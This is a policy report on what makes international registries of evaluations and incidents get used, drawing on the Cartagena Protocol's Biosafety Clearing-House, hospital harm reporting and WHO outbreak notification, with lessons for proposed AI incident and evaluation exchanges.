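# What makes international registries of AI evaluations and incidents get used

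## What these registries are for and how to tell whether they are used

An international registry is a shared store to which several countries send records in an agreed form, so that each can learn from the others. The registry and the people and rules around it make up an exchange. Typically, each country has a national focal point, the office or person that files and receives records, and a secretariat of permanent staff runs the store, chases missing records and analyses what arrives. Governments have run such exchanges for decades for genetically modified organisms, disease outbreaks, air accidents, nuclear plant events, biological laboratories and medicines. They are now starting to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). The government institutes that test advanced AI models have formed a network, and Singapore has proposed a pilot for sharing AI incident reports.

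Some of the older exchanges inform decisions every week. Others are half empty, or hold plenty of records that hardly anyone reads. A working database doesn't guarantee that people will file records or read them, so judging an exchange means tracing its records from the original event to the person who acted in response.

### Two kinds of record, three kinds of commitment

Some exchanges carry evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test or assessment of a product or AI model, with its method and result, and the exchange often includes the decision that a regulator based on it. Each evaluation is produced deliberately, about a named product, on a known date, so gaps are fairly easy to find. If a country's official gazette lists forty approvals and the registry holds thirty, ten are missing. A regulator elsewhere can use the record for reliance, which means basing its own decision on another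 authority's assessment while staying responsible for that decision.

Other exchanges carry reports of incidents, events in which a product or system caused harm or broke its limits, as each scheme defines them. Incidents are unplanned, so someone has to notice each one, connect it with the product and recognise it as reportable, and there is no record of the ones that everyone missed. Many schemes also accept near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because there are many more of them to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

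Countries also differ in how firmly they have committed to file. A treaty duty binds a state in international law, as with the treaty on genetically modified organisms. A political promise is a joint commitment by governments without legal force, and the yearly declarations about biological laboratories rest on one. With voluntary membership, a country chooses to join and accepts the registry's rules, as in the nuclear exchange run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Wei and Heim, countries are generally expected to have a national reporting system before they apply to that exchange. A firmer commitment does not guarantee more records, since a treaty duty that nobody checks may produce fewer than a voluntary registry whose members want to stay in it.

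### From event to decision

The path from an event to a changed decision has six points: the event happens, someone detects it, someone reports it, the report becomes a record that others can use, a reader who could act on the record opens it, and that reader decides differently. Some events drop out at every step, and the losses compound. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left of 1,000 events |
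|---|---|---|
| Event | | 1,000 |
| Detection | 60% | 600 |
| Report | 50% | 300 |
| Usable record | 70% | 210 |
| Reader able to act | 40% | 84 |
| Changed decision | 25% | 21 |

No single step looks disastrous, yet only about 2% of the events lead to a changed decision (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.021). Doubling either the reporting rate or the share of records that are read would double the number of changed decisions to 42. But the steps depend on one another. If readers have time for only 84 records, doubling the reporting rate gives them 420 usable records, but they still read 84 and change 21 decisions. The table also leaves out the main attraction of sharing records across borders, since one good record read in thirty countries can change thirty decisions.

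US government inspectors have counted how many incidents in American hospitals were lost at each stage of reporting. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, identified 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, and asked the hospitals what they had done about each one. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) gives the main finding in its title. The counts are in a companion memo by Maxwell (2025), *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (CMS is the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme). Hospitals answered for 266 of the events and had captured 94 of them in an internal system. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 to an outside body, and they reported 5. Two of the 10 they failed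 to report had contributed to a patient's death.

Hospitals also acted on only some of the events they captured. Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), a news summary of the study, reports that hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and that 11 of the 17 led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring.

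Much of the loss came from how staff defined harm. For 46% of the missed events, staff said they had not considered the event to be harm. Maxwell describes a hospital that did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Staff gave these explanations to an inspector, and a hospital that preferred not to know about harm would offer much the same ones. The one-third reporting rate is also rough, because it is based on only fifteen reportable events, though it is hard to doubt that hospitals underreport. The share of harm events that hospitals missed was lower in the newer study, at 49%, than the 86% HHS OIG had found in 2012.

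### Completeness, and the count that has to come from outside

Completeness is the share of the records that should have been filed that were filed:

completeness = a / (a + c)

Here *a* is the number of true events or decisions on file, and *c* is the number that should be on file but are missing. You can't tell *c* from the registry alone, so a registry with 500 records may hold nearly everything it should or very little of it. In its 2001 guidelines on evaluating disease surveillance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore calls for outside data, such as medical records, to establish the true frequency of what the system is meant to catch. CDC also points to capture–recapture, which estimates the missing number from the overlap between two lists.

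In an example, again with invented numbers, a registry contains 60 events. A search of news reports, made without looking at the registry, finds 40 events, 24 of which are also in the registry. The registry therefore contains 60% of the events found in the news. If it contains the same share of all events, the true total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100, and about 40 are missing from the registry. The method assumes that the two lists miss events independently of each other. If journalists and officials both notice the dramatic cases and overlook the dull ones, the overlap is too large and the registry looks more complete than it is.

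The choice of denominator matters as much as the method. The hospitals' 5 reports out of 15 give a completeness of one third, but Maxwell counted only events that the hospitals had already captured. Including reportable events that the hospitals never noticed would enlarge the denominator without changing the 5. ECDC's *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (2014), a handbook from the European Union's disease control agency, distinguishes under-reporting, where a doctor diagnoses a case but does not pass it on, from under-ascertainment, where nobody diagnoses it. In a system that spans countries, both kinds of loss accumulate, first within each country and then between the country and the centre. ECDC concludes that in practice national detection determines how much the whole system detects. The country with the most reports may therefore simply be the one that searches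 most thoroughly.

Some events are too rare to count in this way. For these, *A surveillance sector review applied to infectious diseases at a country level* recommends scenario exercises, in which officials respond to an invented emergency and evaluators check whether the alert gets through. A registry can also be useful even if it is incomplete. CDC notes that a system that catches a low share of cases can still track a trend if that share stays reasonably constant.

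*Quality and Utility of Information Captured by Surveillance Systems*, a systematic review of 43 evaluations of health surveillance, found "completeness" used to mean both the share of cases that a system detected and the share of the form that was filled in. Blank fields belong under data quality, which is whether a filed record is accurate, specific and current enough to act on. A system can hold many records and still have poor data quality. In European HIV records from 2010, among the countries that supplied each item, 99% of records gave the patient's age but only 31% gave the CD4 cell count, a measure of how far the infection has damaged the immune system. That left little data for anyone studying how late people were diagnosed. False reports also lower data quality, because each one can lead someone to investigate an event that never happened.

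Timeliness is the speed between one step and the next, and how fast an exchange needs to be depends on what the reader has to do. Eleven days would be excellent for the assessment of a new crop, but it can be too long for an infectious disease. CDC cites a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms. By then the infection had time to spread to a second and a third round of people.

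Use means that a reader consults a record and does something because of it. Page views are only a weak sign of this. Both public health agencies define usefulness in terms of action, and CDC asks evaluators to list who used the data and what they did as a result. A small scheme in Kentucky provides a good example. In 1983 health officials there asked for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them, at a cost of $4,299 in staff time and telephone bills. They found nine cases that they would otherwise have missed, gave preventive treatment to those patients' contacts, and prevented an estimated seven further infections. Few international exchanges can trace their results this clearly, partly because their readers work in other governments and have no reason to write back.

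### Who pays and who benefits

The reporter bears the burden of a report, while others get most of the benefit. A country that announces an outbreak may lose tourists and export orders within days, while its neighbours gain time to prepare. A company that reports a fault gives litigants and competitors information they can use against it, and the firms that avoid the same fault don't have to compensate it. Reporting also takes staff time, even when it embarrasses nobody.

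Most of the evidence on why incidents go unreported comes from within individual countries. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting; in one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the report. Regulators, in turn, may avoid asking for incident reports that would reflect badly on their work. A national focal point often has the same incentive, since it may belong to the ministry whose failure the record would document.

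An exchange can make reporting less risky. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA as an outside agency, removes names and, with some exceptions, keeps reports out of enforcement. It has received over two million reports since 1975. But when American railways copied the model, also with NASA running it, only 23 of some 800 companies joined, so confidentiality alone is evidently not enough. An exchange can also make reporting more useful to reporters by giving them access to everyone else's records or sending them a useful analysis.

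The remaining option is to penalize people for not reporting, but this encourages them to exploit limits in the definition of what must be reported. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then left breaches unreported even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. The hospitals faced cuts in their federal payments for failing to report certain infections and still left five of nine unreported. Penalties are even weaker between governments, because an exchange can seldom fine a state.

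### The regulator with few staff

The countries that would gain most from shared records are often the least able to use them. A low-capacity regulator is a public authority with too few staff, laboratories or funds to assess products or investigate incidents alone. It may have nobody who can read a long technical dossier, no equipment to repeat a test, and little leverage over a foreign company for which its market is small. For an AI model, it may lack the computing power and access to the model needed to repeat a test.

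Another country's assessment could fill much of that gap, but only if the reader can tell whether the product is the same, whether local conditions differ in a way that matters, and how far to trust the assessor. A raw feed of incident reports is harder to use because someone has to pick out the reports that matter, and the office lacks the analysts to do it. The same shortage affects the filing of reports. An entry rule like the IAEA's probably protects the quality of the records but keeps out countries that have not yet built a system at home.

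### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices, which can be used to describe how such schemes differ.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable for harm |
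| Actors | Who submits and who receives: users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (a few trusted people know the reporter's name) or anonymous |
| Action afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

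A registry's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Learning depends on candid reports, which the prospect of a fine discourages, and Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. All four intergovernmental systems in their review, three nuclear and one in aviation, aim at learning.

Incident reports and evaluations both help show the level of risk. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a dangerous skill in an AI model, and a test can reveal it before release. After release, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation, and the next stage is a near miss or worse.

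The framework needs some adapting for international use. It describes incident reports, so two of its rows fit evaluations poorly. Its "mandatory" label also assumes an authority that can punish, so treaty duties, political promises and voluntary membership need separate names when the reporters are states. The framework is still a useful check on new proposals. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim reviewed, only three addressed all seven choices; 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not cover what would happen after a report came in.

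The older exchanges examined here have run long enough to produce figures on who filed records and, in some cases, on who read them. Together they cover both kinds of record and all three kinds of commitment. The sample is not random and omits exchanges that closed early or published little about themselves, so the cases can show how a scheme comes to work or fail but not how often that happens.

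## Genetically modified organisms: the Biosafety Clearing-House

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on moving genetically modified organisms between countries. It took effect in 2003 under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) and has 173 members, called Parties. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large growers of modified crops, have not joined. Parties must publish certain information in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online registry run by the CBD's secretariat in Montreal. This information covers evaluations, such as a decision to allow a new maize variety and the risk assessment behind it, and incidents in which a modified organism crosses a border by accident or illegally.

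The treaty requires governments to publish records in the Biosafety Clearing-House, but when the secretariat compared the registry with a second source, it found that most of the countries it could check had left records out. The same governments file their periodic national reports on the same website at a much higher rate.

### What countries have to publish

The Protocol's term is "living modified organism", which covers anything alive that carries a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. A modified maize kernel counts because it can grow, but cornmeal does not. Zimbabwe applies this distinction when food or feed runs short. It imports grain from countries that grow modified crops, and government inspectors supervise the milling so that no kernels end up in the soil.

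The duties depend on what the organism is for. If an exporter wants to send one for release into the environment for the first time, for example as seed, the importing country decides whether to allow it and must send its decision to the applicant and the Clearing-House. Field trials count as releases unless they meet the Protocol's definition of containment.

A separate rule covers organisms meant for food, feed or processing, such as a shipload of soybeans. A country that makes a final decision on the domestic use of such an organism, including its sale, must inform the other Parties through the Clearing-House within 15 days if the organism may be traded across borders. The country that approves a crop is often the one that will export it, so buyers abroad should hear of a new variety soon after its approval.

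Countries must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, along with their biosafety laws, regulations and guidelines. The risk assessments are probably the most valuable part for a regulator with few staff, because they show how another authority reached its decision about the same organism.

Parties have two duties to report incidents, with different thresholds. A Party must notify the Clearing-House and the states that may be affected as soon as it knows of a release that may lead to an unintentional movement across a border, but only if the movement is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity, taking risks to human health into account. Each Party must also make information on its cases of illegal movement available, whether or not they are likely to do such harm.

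### The 2024 cross-check

Every few years each Party answers a long questionnaire on how it is applying the Protocol. The CBD Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) compared these answers with the records in the registry. It covered the reports that 145 Parties had filed by 6 March 2024. For questions about matters that belong in the registry, staff looked for each country's corresponding records. They matched decisions and incidents to the period the report covered, but for laws they accepted records of any date. They also read the comments that countries had added. Staff did much of this by hand because the statistical tools on the new Clearing-House platform, launched in November 2021, were still unfinished.

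| What countries reported | Countries reporting any | Published none | Published some | Matched or exceeded their report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports approved for release | 21 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Food or feed decisions (European Union counted once) | 33 | 19 | 2 | 12 |
| Illegal movements | 28 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Unintentional releases | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The first row looks even worse when we count records instead of countries. Five of the 21 countries said they had approved ten or more organisms for import, six said five to nine, and ten said one to four. That makes at least 90 approvals (5 × 10 + 6 × 5 + 10 × 1). The secretariat found only three matching decisions in the registry, one each from Mexico, Indonesia and Eswatini, so on these figures completeness was at most about 3%. Eswatini, which had approved a single modified cotton, was the only country whose published decisions agreed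 with its report. Three countries also said they had prohibited an organism, but none had published the decision, even though other regulators would particularly want to see refusals.

Parties were better at publishing food and feed decisions. Of the 19 Parties that had taken ten or more such decisions, 11 had published at least some of them, compared with 3 of the 14 that had taken fewer. This may be because an office that files often remembers how to do it. However, China reported 52 approvals and Vietnam 31, and the secretariat found no published food or feed decisions from either.

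The secretariat found no records of unintentional releases in the Clearing-House. Yet in their national reports, seven countries reported between one and four releases that had led, or might have led, to a movement across a border. Three of the seven said they had always notified the Clearing-House and the other states concerned. Fifteen countries also said they had become aware of an unintentional movement into their own territory, which makes the absence of records harder to dismiss.

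The 28 countries that knew of illegal movements had at least 103 cases between them, counted the same way. New Zealand and South Korea published all of their cases, and Germany, Japan and the Netherlands published some.

The method has weaknesses, and several make the registry look more complete than it is. Countries reported their number of decisions in bands, the highest being "10 or more", so a country that had made forty decisions and published twelve could pass as consistent. The check could not detect decisions missing from both the national report and the registry, which may be common because the same small office often contributes to both. It also excluded countries that filed no national report, and they are unlikely to be the most diligent publishers. The secretariat checked only whether a record existed for the period, not whether countries had met the 15-day limit, so a decision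 published two years late would have counted.

### How much of the gap is real

Some of the missing decisions were in the registry but had been filed incorrectly. The form for uploading a decision had a box for indicating that it responded to a request to import the organism. If an official did not tick the box, the upload did not appear in searches for that type of decision. At least one country had filed its limited releases under "any other decisions, notifications, declarations or communication". These countries had more or less met their duty to report, but a regulator elsewhere who ran the same search would also have missed their decisions, just as if they had never been filed.

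Other countries probably counted too many decisions in their national reports. The question concerned imports for release, but some countries seem to have included domestic decisions made without an import request. Mexico mentioned 86 release permits in its comment, of which 29 were for experiments, 44 for pilot programmes and 13 for commercial planting. It is unclear how many of these belonged in the count. New Zealand had approved only medicines for release and said all the approvals were on the Clearing-House. Japan said it had notified the Clearing-House of its one approval, a canola. But the secretariat counted no decisions of this type from either country.

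The form for food and feed decisions did not require officials to state whether a decision concerned domestic use or only import. Some of the records that the secretariat credited to countries may therefore have been import decisions, which could hide gaps in reporting on domestic use. The secretariat has since changed the form to require officials to specify which kind of decision they are reporting.

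Countries that did not publish records of incidents usually explained that the event had been harmless. In 2017 several European countries discovered that garden petunias on sale there had been genetically modified to alter their flower colours. Importers and growers had taken them for ordinary plants. Germany and the Netherlands published records, but Denmark, Estonia, Italy and Slovakia did not. Denmark and Estonia judged that the petunias, and some modified aquarium fish also on sale illegally, were unlikely to do significant harm to biodiversity. New Zealand found that its shops had sold the petunias too. It established that none had taken root in the wild, destroyed packets of seed from one variety, and published its case.

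Denmark's reasoning holds under the rule on unintentional releases, which requires countries to report only releases likely to do significant harm. Under that rule, an empty registry could mean that nothing serious happened. But the rule on illegal movements has no such exemption, and the petunias were illegal imports. Countries seem to have applied the harm threshold to illegal movements as well, or perhaps they saw no point in reporting a flower their neighbours already knew about.

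Some of the unpublished cases look more useful than the petunias. In March 2019 Costa Rica learned of an illegal movement of maize resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate. Officials took samples, mapped where it was growing and destroyed the plants, but they could not determine where the maize had come from. A published record might have reached a country that recognised the variety, or one with the same maize in its fields. Georgia recorded five illegal imports of maize and beans from Türkiye, South Africa and India between 2014 and 2018, and Uruguay detected unauthorised canola and alfalfa in 2019. These countries, along with China and Sudan, said they had destroyed or returned the organisms or would do so. None of them explained why it had not told the Clearing-House, and neither did most of the other countries with unpublished cases.

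As with disease surveillance, the registry is also limited by what each country can detect. Eswatini mentioned porous borders and informal crossings. Indonesia described importers of soybeans and maize who never apply for a safety assessment because they consider their cargo unmodified, even though exporters mix modified and unmodified grain without labelling it.

So the 3% figure for release decisions is unreliable, because confusion over categories affected both sides of the comparison. The finding on illegal movements is firmer, because those records had their own category and the countries had described the cases in writing. The gap has also lasted. The Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol (2026) again noted "numerous instances" in which countries had reported illegal and unintentional movements in the next round of national reports without sharing them through the Clearing-House.

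Some records were also of poor quality. Several countries had entered laws with links that did not work or led to a website where the reader had to search again for the text. Some had published only a draft framework from the early 2000s, which a donor project had helped them write. The secretariat did see progress on laws since a similar review in 2018. The Informal Advisory Committee on the Biosafety Clearing-House (2025), which advises on the registry's development, has since prioritized automatically detecting broken links and missing fields, sending countries alerts to confirm old records, and removing duplicates. The committee cautioned against using AI and large language models for the registry's scientific information.

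### Why the national reports arrive

The fifth round of national reports was due on 28 February 2026. *Upcoming deadline to submit the fifth national report*, a reminder Jafry sent to users for the secretariat before that date, counted 24 reports. By the deadline, 119 Parties (69%) had filed, according to the Compliance Committee. A secretariat message posted after the deadline put the number at 130, and by the committee's meeting in June it was 135 (78%). Countries file these reports through the Clearing-House, so those that filed know how to use the website.

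It helps that everyone knows which reports are missing. Each Party must submit one report by a fixed date, so the secretariat can list those that haven't in minutes. It can't make such a list for import decisions or illegal shipments. Any of several ministries can approve an import on any working day, and the secretariat learns of the approval only if someone files it or the country mentions it in a national report years later. Until then, the secretariat can't send a reminder because it doesn't know the decision exists.

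The secretariat and the committee have a routine for getting countries to file their reports. Jafry warned in the reminder that a late report would not count in the review leading up to the Parties' meeting in October 2026, which gave governments that wanted their experience included a reason to file on time. Three months after the deadline, the secretariat contacts each country that has not filed. The committee's chair was to write to those still missing on 30 November. If a country keeps failing to report, the committee treats it as an individual case and can ask the full meeting of Parties to act.

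The meeting had earlier issued formal cautions to Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea, which had failed to submit their third or fourth reports. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that finances environmental work in developing countries, also offered them money to prepare the missing reports. Belize and Libya accepted the money and filed both their fourth and fifth reports. By June 2026, Papua New Guinea had filed none of its last three, though it told the secretariat that it was having difficulties and planned to submit the fifth that year. Because the countries received both a caution and an offer of money, it is impossible to tell which prompted Belize and Libya to file.

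The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the GEF and the secretariat ran regional workshops on drafting the reports. The secretariat also made guides and an instructional video, and UNEP gave in-country support to some of the governments that had missed the deadline and asked for help.

Late funding hindered reporting. At the advisory committee's meeting in December 2025, less than three months before the deadline, several members noted that many eligible countries had still not received their GEF money. The Compliance Committee later asked for the next round of funds to arrive in good time. It also heard that countries with few staff struggled because reports for the Protocol and its parent convention were due on the same day. Regional filing rates are consistent with a shortage of capacity, although they do not prove it. By June, 95% of Parties in the group of Western European and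 other states had filed, compared with 91% in Eastern Europe and 63% in Asia and the Pacific.

Written requests do not always work, even when the duty is clear. By June 2026, all Parties that could name a focal point for the Clearing-House had done so (the secretariat could not communicate with Afghanistan or Myanmar). But 25 Parties, including Brazil, had not provided a contact point for other states to notify of an accidental release. Seven said they had some biosafety measures but had not published them, and a number of countries had ignored repeated requests to upload theirs. Six more had repeatedly failed to answer requests for a plan to bring their laws into line with the treaty. The committee concluded that it had exhausted its written options with those six, and decided to invite their officials to online meetings.

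The website now also takes a gentler approach, with an "activity spotlight" that highlights countries actively publishing records. The committee thought it could encourage others. Its effect would be worth measuring, because the spotlight rewards everyday filing, which the deadline for national reports does not cover.

### Training people who have nothing to file

Donors had tried to address the skills shortage much earlier. UNEP and the GEF ran a $14.9 million project that trained people in 112 countries to take part in the Clearing-House, at an average of about $133,000 per country. Its 2009 evaluation found that the skills lapsed in countries without a working biosafety system.

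An official who learns to upload a risk assessment at a workshop may return to a ministry that carries out no risk assessments and has no law for approving or refusing imports. The official then has no reason to log in. After a year or two, they have forgotten the procedure or moved to another post, and the next person needs the same course. In a country that decides on several crops a year, officials use the procedure often enough to remember it. This fits the pattern in food and feed decisions, where the countries that took the most decisions were the most likely to publish some of them.

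The missing systems have proved hard to put in place. By 2026 the Compliance Committee was following 18 countries that had submitted plans for introducing the necessary measures, and it admitted that progress on this obligation had been limited despite its efforts and some limited funding. It recognised that technical staff can help draft a biosafety law but cannot control whether their parliament passes it. Yemen expected to adopt a law by the end of 2027 but then reported that national circumstances were delaying the work. Kyrgyzstan reported adopting a law, and the committee then urged it to publish the text on the Clearing-House.

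Training continued under a third UNEP-GEF project on the Clearing-House, which had reached its closing stage by the end of 2025. The advisory committee praised the project and discussed how to maintain its outputs and whether its network of regional advisers, experts who help countries use the registry, could become a permanent arrangement under the Convention. Advisers whom officials can call when they need to file something may suit small offices better than a course. But a network that depends on one project after another is liable to disappear just as officials have learned whom to call.

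### Looking for readers

There is much less evidence about whether anyone acts on the records than about their supply. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists the measures the Parties use to track progress, including the number of active users and visits. Web traffic from June 2023 to June 2024 is the baseline for comparison with March 2025 to February 2026. Both periods fall after the launch of the new platform, so the comparison cannot show whether the redesign brought in more readers. The second period also covers the months when governments were preparing their national reports, and officials who logged in to file them would have raised the traffic without reading anyone else's records. On the other hand, the secretariat has been building tools that let national websites display Clearing-House records directly,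 and someone who reads a record that way may not be counted as a visitor.

Another indicator is the share of published decisions with a risk assessment attached, which the review compares between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. Because this share counts only decisions in the registry, a country that publishes nothing does not lower it, and one that uploads many overdue decisions without their assessments would lower it while improving the registry.

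The review's measure of completeness is even weaker. It is the percentage of Parties that make mandatory information available to the Clearing-House, based on the Parties' own answers in their national reports. In 2024, the secretariat often could not match such answers to records. Repeating that cross-check would measure completeness far better, but it is slow manual work, and the secretariat describes its staff as limited and its technical budget as a continuing difficulty.

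An account from a regulator who opened a record and then did something different would settle the matter. The comments in the national reports are the closest thing to first-hand testimony. In those that the CBD Secretariat quoted, officials describe sampling fields, recalling papaya seed, returning cargo and destroying plants, but none describes acting on a record from the Clearing-House. This is only weak evidence that officials don't use the records, because the questions were about what countries had filed, not what they had read. Some officials used regional channels instead. When Slovakia received word of modified petunias in a consignment that supposedly came from there, it investigated, told the public, and informed the European Commission so that the Commission could tell other member states. Another country said it had notified potentially affected states through European Union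 procedures and sent nothing to the Clearing-House. These governments already used the regional channel as part of their work, so reporting to the Clearing-House was an extra step.

Other databases collect the same kinds of records. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) runs a platform on genetically modified foods, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own database, and a European initiative called EUginius runs a third. In December 2025 the advisory committee called for a mechanism for the FAO and the Clearing-House to coordinate on newly approved organisms that might belong in both databases. The FAO, the OECD and the CBD secretariat were still working to align the categories they use for modified traits, such as resistance to insects. The committee also wanted the national authorities behind the different databases to cooperate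 to keep their information consistent, which suggests that the databases sometimes contradict each other.

Because of this overlap, a small regulator has several databases to file in and search. The overlap also makes it harder to judge how much the Clearing-House is used, because a regulator who never opens it may have read about the same approval elsewhere. The other databases could help in checking whether the Clearing-House is complete, since the records could be compared without waiting for the next national reports. But the databases are not fully independent, because the same office may submit an approval to several of them.

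The advisory committee seems unsure how well known the Clearing-House is. More than twenty years after the Protocol took effect, the committee stressed the need to raise the registry's profile and planned to draw up an outreach strategy.

### The meeting in Yerevan

The Parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that they adopted eight decisions under the Cartagena Protocol on 23 October, based on a count by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment of living modified organisms among the topics of the conference's decisions.

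The committees had sent proposals on the Clearing-House to the meeting in Yerevan. A work plan on the Biosafety Clearing-House website called for the meeting to take note of the advisory committee's recommendations on matters such as broken links, and for a training workshop alongside it. The Compliance Committee wanted the Parties to remind one another of their duty to publish their laws, and to urge those with gaps to make all the required information available and keep it current. It also proposed that the Parties express "grave concern" about Papua New Guinea and ask the committee to consider possible measures, for a decision at the following meeting. Even if adopted word for word, these proposals would rely mainly on persuasion.

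Funding was more contentious. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), negotiators preparing the review in August had agreed on wording on using qualitative information from the national reports and strengthened the provisions on scientific and technical capacity, but had not settled how to raise funds. The Compliance Committee had asked for specific GEF funding to help countries put biosafety laws and administrative systems in place. In countries where earlier training lapsed, such funding would probably do more for the registry than another reminder, because it would give officials decisions to publish.

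## Disease outbreaks: notification under the International Health Regulations

The Biosafety Clearing-House depends on governments to file their own records. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose secretariat runs the exchange of information on disease outbreaks, can also act on a newspaper story or a doctor's message. It asks the government concerned about the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply. In 2025, governments replied in time to 61% of WHO's requests. They have a reason to hesitate, because confirming an outbreak may lead other countries to refuse entry to their travellers.

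These duties come from the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 countries. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), to cover any event that could spread disease across borders. The latest amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

### How a country decides whether to notify

Each country has a national focal point that WHO can reach at any hour. Staff there collect information from clinics, laboratories, border posts and other ministries, and pass urgent news to WHO.

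Four diseases require notification after a single case: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, influenza of a subtype new to humans, and SARS. For other events, officials work through four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

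A country must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its public health impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Officials must always apply this test to certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, but an unidentified illness can also qualify. Designers of AI incident schemes have borrowed the test for their own escalation criteria.

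According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, national officials have 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 hours to notify WHO. A country that learns of a risk abroad, for example because an infected traveller arrives, also has 24 hours to report it. These limits don't cover the time before an event reaches national officials, so a country can meet all of them even if a rural clinic takes three weeks to suspect something. Local and regional offices are likely to affect reporting speed more than the national office does, according to the same article.

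WHO uses a password-protected website, the Event Information Site, to tell other governments in confidence what they need to know. It generally holds back a country's own notification until there is a reason to release it, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that the country can't contain the event. It also describes some events publicly in its Disease Outbreak News. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* counts 2,789 of these bulletins between 1996 and 2019 and calls them WHO's only official public record of past outbreaks.

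When WHO learns of an event from an unofficial source, it must ask the government to verify the report before acting on it. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply what it knows. If the government declines WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" tell other countries what it has learned, taking the government's views into account. The word "should" leaves WHO some discretion, but a government cannot count on keeping an event private by staying silent.

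### An unexplained illness in Ituri

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area in the Ituri province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Many patients were dying, and four health workers had died within four days. WHO (2026) gave these details in its first bulletin on the outbreak, without naming the sender of the alert. Officials applying the four questions that day could have answered them like this:

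| Question | What the alert and the map showed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious effect on public health? | High mortality, with health workers among the dead | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had identified the illness | Yes |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Heavy traffic through a province that borders Uganda and South Sudan | Probably |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Depended on the diagnosis | Unclear |

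Two clear yeses are enough, so the event qualified before anyone knew what the disease was.

The diagnosis took another ten days. Staff at the provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard rapid test, which detects a different species of Ebola virus, and every result was negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then found an Ebola-type virus in eight samples and identified it on 15 May as Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no licensed vaccine. The government declared an outbreak the same day. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

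WHO also reported in its bulletin that its staff were still following up with the focal points in the DRC and Uganda about the official notification. It is unclear whether the notifications were late or incomplete, but responders had started work without waiting for them.

Most of the delay came before laboratory confirmation. The first known patient, another health worker, fell ill on 24 April. WHO described a four-week gap before confirmation, although its own dates are about three weeks apart. WHO thought health workers had not suspected Ebola because other infections with similar symptoms were circulating. Fighting in the province also kept investigators from reaching patients and made it hard to move samples safely.

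The true gap may be much longer. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), a Deutsche Welle story, reports that the first infections probably came well before the declaration, though how long before is disputed. The 24-hour limit starts after the national assessment, so it could do little about the weeks or months in which nobody recognised the disease. ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports 9,277 confirmed cases and 4,478 deaths in the DRC by mid-October.

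### Who gives the first word

Studies of whether governments or outsiders report first seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure different things. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2021), WHO's office for the Americas, looked at how WHO first heard of 73 events in the region. National authorities were the first source for 51 (70%), and 31 of those came through the focal point. WHO staff found another 12 in the media.

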